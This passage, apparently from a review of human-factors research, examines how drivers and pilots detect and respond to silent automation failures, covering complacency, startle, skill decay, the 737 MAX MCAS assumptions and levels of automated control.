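After a silent failure, the measured response time includes the time the driver takes to notice it, so the experimenter has to decide when the failure first became noticeable. This is easy if a pedestrian steps into the road, but a steering fault may move the car out of its lane so gradually that no single moment stands out.

A slow response to a gradual fault can be safer than a fast response to a sudden one. Suppose a car has 80 cm between its side and the lane line, and the driver notices after it has drifted 40 cm and takes another second to respond. If the car drifts at 0.1 m/s, the driver responds after 5 seconds with 30 cm to spare. At 0.4 m/s, the driver responds after 2 seconds, but the car is already on the line. Mole, Pekkanen, Sheppard and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that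 both the severity of a steering failure and the driver's mental load affected how long drivers took to respond and how much their times varied. A response time therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how severe the failure was and how far the car had strayed.

Some supervisors never respond, so they have no response time to average. In the invented results below, ten people supervise car A and another ten supervise car B. Each car fails to detect an obstacle and will hit it 8 seconds later unless the supervisor acts.

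| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Response times in seconds | 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.6, 5.4, 6.3, 7.0 | 2.1, 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.5, 3.9 |
| Drivers who never responded | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the recorded times | 4.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Median, with non-responders counted as slowest | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Responded within 4 seconds | 60% | 60% |
| Responded within 8 seconds | 100% | 60% |

Car B's average is more than a second faster, even though four of its drivers did nothing before the crash. The problem doesn't show in the median either. Entering 8 seconds for each of the four raises car B's average to 4.95 seconds, which is still too low because these drivers would have acted after 8 seconds or not at all.

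Statisticians call such observations censored because the experimenter knows only that the response would have taken longer than 8 seconds. Experimenters can account for them by reporting the share of all drivers who had responded by each moment, as in the last two rows. If the time to impact differs between drivers, perhaps because they chose their own speeds, a Kaplan–Meier curve estimates this share by counting each driver only while that driver still had time to act.

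### What people learn by controlling

Experience controlling a system helps people notice when its behavior changes. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had 18 people either control or monitor a system shown on a two-dimensional tracking display. Participants had to detect occasional changes in the system's behavior, and they did so faster and more accurately when they were in control.

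People who first practiced controlling the system were better at detecting changes when they later monitored it, but practice at monitoring gave no such benefit to people who later took control. This supports Bainbridge's concern about a generation of supervisors who have never run the plant by hand. It also means that an experiment with today's drivers, who all learned to drive manually, may overestimate how well future drivers will detect failures.

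A person controlling a system has information that someone monitoring it lacks. In an earlier experiment with 16 people, reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens examined how much people rely on vision and how much on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard they are working. Participants had to detect changes in the order of the control dynamics. For example, a stick that used to set an object's speed might start to set its acceleration. Someone holding the stick can feel at once that a familiar movement no longer has its usual effect, while someone watching an autopilot can only see that the object is moving oddly.

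Participants in both experiments knew that changes would come and were watching for them. The results show how well people detect failures they expect, which may be very different from how well they detect a failure after a long period without problems.

### Rare failures and competing tasks

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean sustained attention to rare signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, explains that supervisors need vigilance to notice when automated equipment malfunctions.

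Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a simplified flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant throughout each half-hour session for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

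After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether reliability varied or not. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and participants missed them because they had other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues described the result as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced "complacency" affects performance.

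Even the reliable automation in that experiment failed far more often than a commercial car or autopilot would. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore gave each participant only one failure, either early or late in a half-hour session. Fewer people detected it when it came late. This design is closer to real supervision, but it records only whether each participant detected a single failure. An experimenter needs about 39 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between detection rates of 80 percent and 50 percent.

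### Complacency or a sensible use of attention

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A supervisor with several tasks has to divide attention between them, and may check each as often as it deserves yet still miss a failure in one while looking at another. To show that a supervisor was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the supervisor should have looked, then show that the supervisor looked less often.

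Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a failure stays visible on a gauge for 10 seconds and occurs once every 1,000 seconds on average. A look at the gauge catches any failure that began in the last 10 seconds, so it has about a 1 percent chance of catching one. If the supervisor loses 100 points for each missed failure, a look is worth 1 point on average. If each look also loses 0.4 points on other tasks, the best strategy is to look every 10 seconds. This remains the best strategy when failures become half as common, because a look is still worth 0.5 points. When they become half as common again, a look is worth only 0.25 points, and the best strategy is never to look, even though the supervisor will then miss every failure.

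*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to data from an earlier flight simulation. In its model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation strayed further from this optimum, which seems to suggest they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

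Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, kept the term "complacency" but made attention central to explaining it. They argued that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. This suggests that complacency is not merely beginners' carelessness, which should fade with experience.

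Both sides hold that people miss failures because their attention is on something else, so they disagree less than the argument suggests. Moray and Inagaki are right that the number of misses alone cannot show whether someone monitored badly, so an experimenter who wants to blame the supervisor should record where that person looked. But whether it is sensible to look elsewhere depends on whose interests one considers. A driver who reads messages in a Level 2 car may gain something on every trip and never meet a failure, while a pedestrian bears much of the risk. Anyone deciding whether a human fallback will work also has to count every missed failure, even if the supervisor had good reason to be looking elsewhere.

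### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found that drivers could look straight at an obstacle and still do nothing. They tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track, in a car that followed another almost flawlessly for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved aside, revealing a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead.

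The first 30 drivers had brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Their car braked by itself for the obstacle. Only six steered, and only one did so before the car began to brake. More than a third had looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at some point during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen had read a manual that stressed their responsibility to intervene. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which included a video of a car failing to detect an obstacle in the road. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too long, and half of the trained drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

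Drivers who got reminders looked at the road 93 percent of the time from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76 percent for drivers who didn't. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent). Holding the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers without them.

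Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to act. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 indicated that they realized too late that they had to intervene. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, while those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced some of them more than their training did.

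Seeing the car make a mistake did not correct this expectation for everyone. Halfway through the drive, the 16 drivers with the manual saw the car drift into the next lane. Six of them let it drift, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag.

Expectation probably does not explain every crash. Among the trained drivers, 38 percent of those who crashed had glanced away from the road in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Drivers rated their trust after the event, when someone who had just hit a balloon car might well cite trust as the reason. They also knew that they were in a test, with a safety driver on board, and two of them had deliberately chosen not to intervene. No group drove manually, so there is no measure of how many manual drivers would have hit the same obstacles. The 28 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a public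 road. There is stronger evidence that watching the road is not enough, because so many drivers hit an obstacle they had been looking at.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, distinguished seeing a hazard from acting on it. In the University of Leeds simulator, 48 people drove through a town twice by hand and twice with hands-off automation, in daylight and after dark. The experimenters told them the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across the driver's path. In half of these events, the hazard materialized (for instance, the pedestrian stepped into the road).

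Drivers looked at these hazards equally early in both modes, but they began to brake or steer later when the automation was on. The times below are relative to the moment the hazard materialized.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Level 2 automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

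When driving by hand, people often slowed down or moved over in case the pedestrian stepped out, but when supervising the automation, they tended to wait until the danger was more immediate. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may still have expected the car to respond, as on the Volvo test track, or that they needed extra time to take hold of the wheel. The instructions may also explain the delay, because drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to brake for a pedestrian who might stop.

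Lee and colleagues excluded trials with technical problems and trials in which they recorded no reaction. These exclusions could not have changed their averages much, because at least 184 of the 192 trials remained for each type of hazard that materialized. In an experiment where a quarter of drivers never respond, the same rule would hide the main result by leaving those drivers out.

Supervisors may also be worse at recognizing hazards. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes work at Macquarie University in which people using automation recognized hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness. This does not contradict the eye-tracking results from Leeds, because a driver can look at something without recognizing it as a hazard. The length of the drive may matter too. Lee and colleagues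 cite a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and others in which supervisors and manual drivers recognized hazards about equally well overall, but supervisors' performance declined faster as the drive went on. The drives in Leeds lasted only about 9 minutes each.

Holding the wheel can help drivers respond much sooner when the steering itself fails. In Hussain, Large and Harvey's (2025) *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better*, hands-on drivers first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after a silent failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted over the lane line. Reaching for the wheel usually takes less than 2 seconds, so most of the 4.8-second difference must have come from noticing the failure or deciding to act. Drivers who hold the wheel can perhaps feel that the steering has changed, much as the people controlling Kessel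 and Wickens's display could feel a change in its dynamics. This would also explain why holding the wheel did not help the Volvo drivers, since a car that has failed to detect a garbage bag steers as it did before.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between car and driver. Under shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time. Under traded control, the car steers alone until the driver applies enough force to take over. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. The 24 participants reacted sooner under shared control and kept a longer time to collision.

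The reaction times are not strictly comparable, because George and colleagues defined a reaction differently for each type of control. Under shared control, a reaction meant that the driver and car were pushing the wheel in opposite directions, and under traded control, it meant that the driver took over. The difference in time to collision does not depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control helped. But participants knew that the automation might cause collisions and met a failure on every automated drive, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who have stopped expecting failures. The drivers' impressions were again a poor guide, because those who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control.

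*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of owning such a car. In the study, 45 people supervised a Level 2 car on the same simulated 25-minute city commute on five different days. The car tracked their gaze and warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time or for 10 seconds out of 30. The study also included silent failures, during which the display still showed the automation as active.

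Nkusi and colleagues found the number of critical responses to these failures alarming, even with the gaze warnings. In one of their two studies, the car had occasionally reached a limit and issued a takeover request 4 seconds before switching off. Drivers who had experienced these limits kept watching the road better and intervened better. The opposite effect was also possible, since drivers who get a request at every known limit might come to rely on requests. However, the two studies had different participants, which may explain part of the difference.

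A display that shows what the car has detected could make some silent failures visible, because a pedestrian the car has missed would be missing from the display too. Wang tested displays of this kind, projected onto the driver's view of the road, with 48 people in a simulator by day and by night. Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' situation awareness most, while showing what it was about to do was better at matching their trust to its abilities. The displays also improved takeovers, apparently by improving awareness. A driver who has stopped looking at the road would not see the display either, so it is likely to help most with the problem found on the Volvo test track, where drivers saw the obstacle and assumed that the car had detected it too.

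## Testing pilots on autopilot failures and surprises

Autopilots can also fail silently. In 1965, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed pilots 3 seconds to respond to an autopilot fault in normal climb, cruise and descent, and 1 second on a low approach. During certification, a test pilot lets the fault run for that long before recovering, and the autopilot passes only if the airplane is still within safe limits at that point. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) gives these limits for small airplanes as 60 degrees of bank and loads between 0 and 2 g.

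The FAA based the delays on procedures that required at least one pilot to monitor the airplane and the autopilot at all times. The delay is shorter on approach, usually on the grounds that pilots probably watch their instruments more closely there. Both arguments describe what pilots should do, and there was little evidence of what they actually did. Cooling and Herbers, writing in a law journal in 1983, knew of no studies that supported either delay. An FAA office later suggested that the figures came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at an Air Force base, according to Beringer and Harris, who cite no publication for it. An international panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification in 2019 also found no supporting studies, according to GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written by a working group of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

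The 3 seconds start when the pilot recognizes the fault, which may be long after it begins. Certification practice allows 1 more second for recognizing an obvious fault, so a pilot in cruise has 4 seconds from when the fault begins. A subtle fault has no fixed allowance, but the autopilot fails certification if the airplane exceeds its limits before the pilot notices.

### Autopilot failures in a simulator

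Beringer and Harris, who worked for the FAA, wanted to know how typical private and commercial pilots would respond. In their first study, 29 pilots with at least 300 hours of experience flew a simulator configured as a Piper Malibu, a small propeller airplane. The researchers told them the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. Each pilot met four failures, 13 to 15 minutes apart, over a little more than an hour.

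In one of these, the autopilot rolled the airplane past its intended bank angle at 6 degrees per second. Pilots disconnected the autopilot between 1.8 and 107.1 seconds after the fault began, about half of them within 8 seconds. Ten pilots left the autopilot on and flew against it, either by overpowering it or by using a mode that let them steer, so a late disconnection does not mean that the pilot did nothing until then. The table separates these pilots from those who disconnected at once.

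| Fault | Average time to disconnect, if done at once | Average time to disconnect, after overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded roll, 6° per second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Roll sensor fault, 1° per second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Pitch sensor fault, 0.2° per second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

Even the pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once after the commanded roll took longer, on average, than the 4 seconds that certification practice allows from its onset. But these times don't establish whether pilots act within 3 seconds of recognizing a fault, because nobody recorded when they recognized it. A pilot who disconnected 17 seconds after the pitch sensor failed may have noticed the problem only 2 seconds before acting. Testing the 3-second assumption directly would require some sign of recognition, such as a remark or a glance at the right instrument.

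Some pilots wanted to keep the autopilot on so they could diagnose the fault before acting, and an owner who can describe a fault to the technician may pay less for the repair. But overriding the autopilot by hand while it is on can be dangerous. If a pilot pushes against its pitch control for more than a few seconds, the autopilot may adjust the trim, which sets the airplane's nose-up or nose-down balance, in the opposite direction. The pilot then has to use more force the longer they push.

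Three pilots never diagnosed the pitch sensor fault and flew by hand with the autopilot still on. Beringer and Harris left them out of the averages, which makes those averages too low, as in experiments that leave out drivers who never respond.

In the fourth failure, the electric trim motor ran away nose-up. The median time to a first action was 6.9 seconds, but the median time to pull the circuit breaker, the only action that would fix the problem, was 23.5 seconds. Only three pilots responded in the best way, by holding down the disconnect button and then pulling the breaker. Two pilots never heard the warning tone, possibly because of high-frequency hearing loss. About half the pilots met this failure on approach and the others while climbing. The two groups' average response times did not differ significantly, so the study does not support the shorter delay on approach, although a difference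 of a second or two could easily go undetected in groups this small.

Despite these slow responses, only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank, and only in one recovery. The faults developed slowly enough to leave time for a late response.

### When a quick response was not enough

Beringer and Harris therefore tested 24 pilots, some of them from the first study, on failures that were more dangerous or harder to notice. When the roll motor ran to its limit, the airplane rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second and could have passed 60 degrees in as little as 4 seconds. The median time to a first response was 3.1 seconds, and no pilot took longer than 4.9. The airplane reached an average bank of 38 degrees. This result is the most favorable to the certification assumption. The fault was impossible to miss, and the first response it needed was to turn the controls the other way.

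Diagnosing a failed instrument took far longer. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly, and the autopilot followed it into a bank. Pilots first brought the wings level after 22 seconds on average but took 59 seconds to identify the failed instrument. A faint horizon between cloud layers, which a pilot inside a cloud would not have seen, helped them regain control before they understood what had gone wrong.

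The nose-down trim runaway was the most dangerous failure. Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover, and the researchers froze the simulation because the airplane was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. Yet the median time to a first action was only 6.1 seconds, slightly shorter than for the nose-up runaway. At first, the autopilot hid the fault by holding the nose up against the trim. Most pilots first disconnected the autopilot, which is the right response to most autopilot faults but only a first step for this one. Briefly pressing the disconnect button removed the opposing force without stopping the trim motor. A warning tone made no obvious difference, since it had sounded for seven of the 13 pilots who did not recover.

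These results may overstate the difficulty of real failures in some ways and understate it in others. The real autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but the researchers disabled this feature in the simulation to test the worst case. The simulator also did not move, so pilots could not feel the airplane roll or drop. But pilots who have just had one failure will be watching for the next, much as drivers take over faster the second time. The pilots were also not novices. In the second study, half were instructors and half held an airline transport license, though their autopilot training was a median of three years old.

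### Startle and surprise

Accident investigators often say that a crew was startled or surprised, but psychologists distinguish the two. Startle is a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. When an expected event doesn't happen, a pilot can be surprised but not startled. A loud noise can startle even a pilot who knew it was coming.

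*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023) reports that the first muscle movements of a startle begin about 14 milliseconds after the event. Startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person has revised the mistaken expectation, so its duration depends on how wrong the expectation was.

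Even when an alert is clear, pilots can spend most of their response time deciding what to do. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, cites simulator studies from the early 1980s of alerts that demanded immediate action. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect the message, 5 to 6 seconds to decide on a response and 1 to 2 seconds to begin it. The original researchers concluded that designers should allow 8 to 11 seconds, at least twice what the certification assumption allows. However, the studies used only one type of aircraft.

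Pilots can respond much faster if they have decided in advance what to do. Cardosi and colleagues also describe tests of a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend. In an early test, pilots began to respond after 1 to 7 seconds. With a later prototype, which alerted them to the other aircraft 40 seconds before the instruction, they began to respond in less than 2 seconds. They had also received several instructions in the same session, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Pilots took longer than usual when the system reversed an instruction, for instance by telling them to climb after telling them to descend.

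### The same stall, expected and unexpected

A wrong expectation can delay even a well-practiced response because the pilot first has to recognize that the response applies. Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), explain this in terms of "frames", which are structures of related knowledge and procedures. A pilot who expects a routine climb interprets the instruments within that frame. If the airplane stalls instead, this pilot, unlike one who expected the stall, has to switch frames before the stall procedure comes to mind. Switching takes effort and is vulnerable to stress.

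In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on emergencies that airlines regularly train for, such as a stall or an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways when an emergency was presented as it was in training, but their responses were slower, less appropriate and more varied when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly. According to GAMA, even their responses to expected events took substantially longer than the FAA's guidance assumes. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots.

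Landman and colleagues compared how airline pilots responded to expected and unexpected stalls. They had 20 pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, practice recovering from stalls in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in 5 seconds while the trim moved nose-up without the pilot's knowledge. In one condition, the experimenters had told pilots that a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, pilots believed they had moved on to an experiment about illusions of motion, and the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half the pilots faced the expected stall first, and the other half faced the unexpected one first.

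The experimenters scored four parts of the FAA's recovery procedure, the most important of which is to push the nose down first.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
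| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average time to a first response rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. Surprise does not explain all of this increase, because pilots were looking at the motion sickness scale, down beside the throttle levers, when the stall began. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that this distraction probably affected the timing. It may also have affected the order of the pilots' actions. The stall was slightly uneven, so one wing would drop if the pilot did not respond soon enough. A pilot who responded 2 seconds later therefore had more reason to correct the roll while pushing the nose down, which counted as an error.

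The pilots' ratings support the distinction between surprise and startle. On a scale from 0 to 10, average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle only from 1.2 to 4.3. Neither anxiety nor the rise in heart rate differed significantly between the two conditions, so the pilots were evidently not too frightened to remember the procedure. One pilot described having to switch to a different mental image of the task. All of them recovered without a dangerous loss of altitude. However, many also missed parts of the procedure when they knew the stall was coming, so the results may not apply to pilots who have trained until the recovery is automatic.

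### Training pilots for the first half minute

If the delay comes from reinterpreting the situation, a pilot might benefit from having something safe to do in the meantime. Mike Gillen, an airline captain and human factors researcher, tested this idea with 40 two-person crews (Jackman, 2017, *Training for Startle*). Some crews received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a fixed sequence: setting the nose on the horizon, setting power to 80 percent, leveling the wings, and only then analyzing what was wrong.

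Half the crews faced a sudden loss of airspeed data at high altitude, similar to the failure that preceded the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The others had a landing gear warning while running low on fuel. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 met the FAA standard for airline pilots, untrained crews averaged 2.67 at high altitude and 2.60 at low altitude. Trained crews averaged 3.72 and 3.70. At high altitude, correctly identifying the problem influenced the outcome most. Every crew eventually recovered, so the scores measure only how well crews coped.

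The improvement may not last, and Gillen called for research over longer intervals. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Dutch aerospace research center NLR for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), trained 40 KLM pilots in a similar technique. Afterwards they collected information more effectively when something unexpected happened, and classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone. But NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition to make the technique effective over time. In the first study by Beringer and Harris, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54 for three of the four faults.

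### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose manual skill through years of monitoring. Pilots are a good group for testing this because many fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight. In a 2014 study, Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the airplane was mostly intact, even though many reported that they rarely practiced.

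The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. Without a map display, some struggled to keep track of their position or decide on the next navigation step. They also had difficulty recognizing instrument failures. Pilots who reported more mind wandering while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks. These results fit Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about physical skill. The link with mind wandering also suggests that what supervisors do during uneventful hours matters, as well as how many of those hours there are.

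Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that, among 66 professional pilots, those who had recently flown more by hand also flew more precisely by hand in a simulator, especially in holding their airspeed. This suggests that manual skill depends to some extent on practice, although a pilot's control can become measurably less precise and still be good enough to pass a check. The researchers did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so some of the relationship may reflect that skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

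When a human is the fallback, the loss of cognitive skill is a greater concern than the loss of manual skill. A pilot who can hold the airplane level but cannot tell which instrument has failed may keep following the wrong one. An hour of hand flying in good weather, with every instrument working, would do little to prevent this.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's assessment of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. As first delivered, it acted on the reading of a single sensor. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again 5 seconds later if the reading was still high.

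According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an MCAS malfunction, could counter it with the normal flight controls, and would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls. If the nose-down movements continued, it assumed pilots would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using two switches to cut power to the trim motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

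Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, not the sensor failure that might cause it. On the actual flights, the faulty sensor also set off both the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to recognize several problems at once instead of one, and most of the warnings pointed to something other than the stabilizer.

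Three crews responded differently to this failure. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the trim back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and completed the flight. On the airplane's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about 6 minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the airplane was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that trim power was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and all 157 people on board died.

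Takeover time describes these flights poorly. The crews responded to the first nose-down movement within seconds, as Boeing had assumed they would, but they did not go straight to the runaway stabilizer procedure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB relied on the preliminary accident reports and was examining the certification process, so it did not judge how well the crews performed.

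Some 20 years before the 737 MAX entered service, more than half the pilots in the second study by Beringer and Harris failed to recover from a nose-down trim runaway. They were flying a simulated light airplane alone, with a different trim system from the MAX's, so the result can't be used to estimate how many airline crews would have coped with MCAS. But the study, published by the FAA, was a warning that pilots may not quickly find the right procedure for this type of failure.

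### Rules since the accidents

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. FAA guidance specifies how long test pilots should wait before recovering, and the international panel was concerned that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault.

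Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires anyone seeking approval for a new or modified airliner to use realistic assumptions about pilot response times, but only after the FAA has reviewed the existing assumptions and issued regulations. Applicants must then base their assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation and take account of scientific consensus. The law also requires the FAA to ensure that manufacturers include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

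Neither the law nor the research provides a figure to replace the 3 seconds. In 2023, GAMA's working group recommended that industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times. A year later, Cardosi and colleagues found few published data, partly because manufacturers treat their results as proprietary. They concluded that no valid method exists for reliably predicting what pilots will do in actual operations. A single new number would have the same weakness as the old one, because response time varies with the failure. In the same simulator, the same pilots took a median of 3 seconds to first respond to a violent roll and 12 seconds to a slow pitch drift.

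After the inquiries, the FAA still listed its old guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), as active in October 2025. According to GAMA, this circular recommends at least 1 second for recognition and 1 to 3 seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight. The corresponding regulation assumes only that the pilot acts "within a reasonable period of time" (Code of Federal Regulations, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*). In June 2026, the FAA proposed a broad revision of its certification rules for large airplanes. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the proposal as deregulatory, though it is also meant to address NTSB recommendations. The FAA has extended the public comment period.

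Light airplanes also still depend on a quick human response. In May 2026, the British regulator expanded its safety notice *Autopilots and Trim Runaways in General Aviation Aircraft*, which sets out what pilots should do immediately if the trim runs away. The new version adds checks for the organizations that manage and maintain these airplanes, so that fewer pilots have to deal with a runaway.

### Recalling a pilot who is resting

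Manufacturers have proposed long flights on which one pilot would rest during cruise while the other flew alone, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. These flights would depend more heavily on the FAA's original premise that at least one pilot is always monitoring. A pilot flying alone could fall asleep or become ill, and would have no second pilot at the controls who might catch a missed fault.

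The resting pilot would then be the fallback, and would face a much harder takeover than any pilot in the experiments above. That pilot might have to wake up, return to the controls and work out what had happened from a colleague who was busy or unconscious. Even drivers who only had to sit up and take the wheel drove worse after sleep when given 15 seconds to take over. A certification delay of 3 seconds is irrelevant to someone in a bunk, so the airplane would have to fly safely by itself until that pilot could take over.

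EASA commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flights with two. The study, published in 2025, concluded that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The concerns included sleep inertia, incapacitation of the pilot flying alone and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA said it would instead look at how more advanced cockpits could make flights with two pilots safer.

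## Deciding how much work to leave with the supervisor

A resting pilot has handed over all the flying, but designers can leave the supervisor some of the work. For example, a machine can propose an action and wait for the supervisor's consent, or carry out a plan the supervisor chose. Bainbridge argued that operators' picture of the process consists of their own predictions and decisions. If so, supervisors who still make some decisions should recover better when the automation fails.

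### Losing track while paying attention

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions.

| Level of control | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, unaided |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation |
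| Consent | The system, if the person agrees |
| Veto | The system, unless the person objects |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. People who had worked with full automation took longer over their next decision and had lower situation awareness than people who had been deciding by hand all along. The intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

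Participants' answers to questions about the situation suggested a reason. They knew the basic facts about equally well at every level of control, but with more automation they understood less of what those facts meant for their decisions. If their attention had wandered, they should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must compare the options and work out how each fact bears on them, while someone given a recommendation can read the same facts without doing so. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

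The experiment shows that passive processing can do harm without inattention, but it is weaker evidence about which of the two does more harm in general, because participants had no other task to distract them. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed failures mainly when they had other work to do. A driver using a phone is probably affected by both.

### Which part to keep

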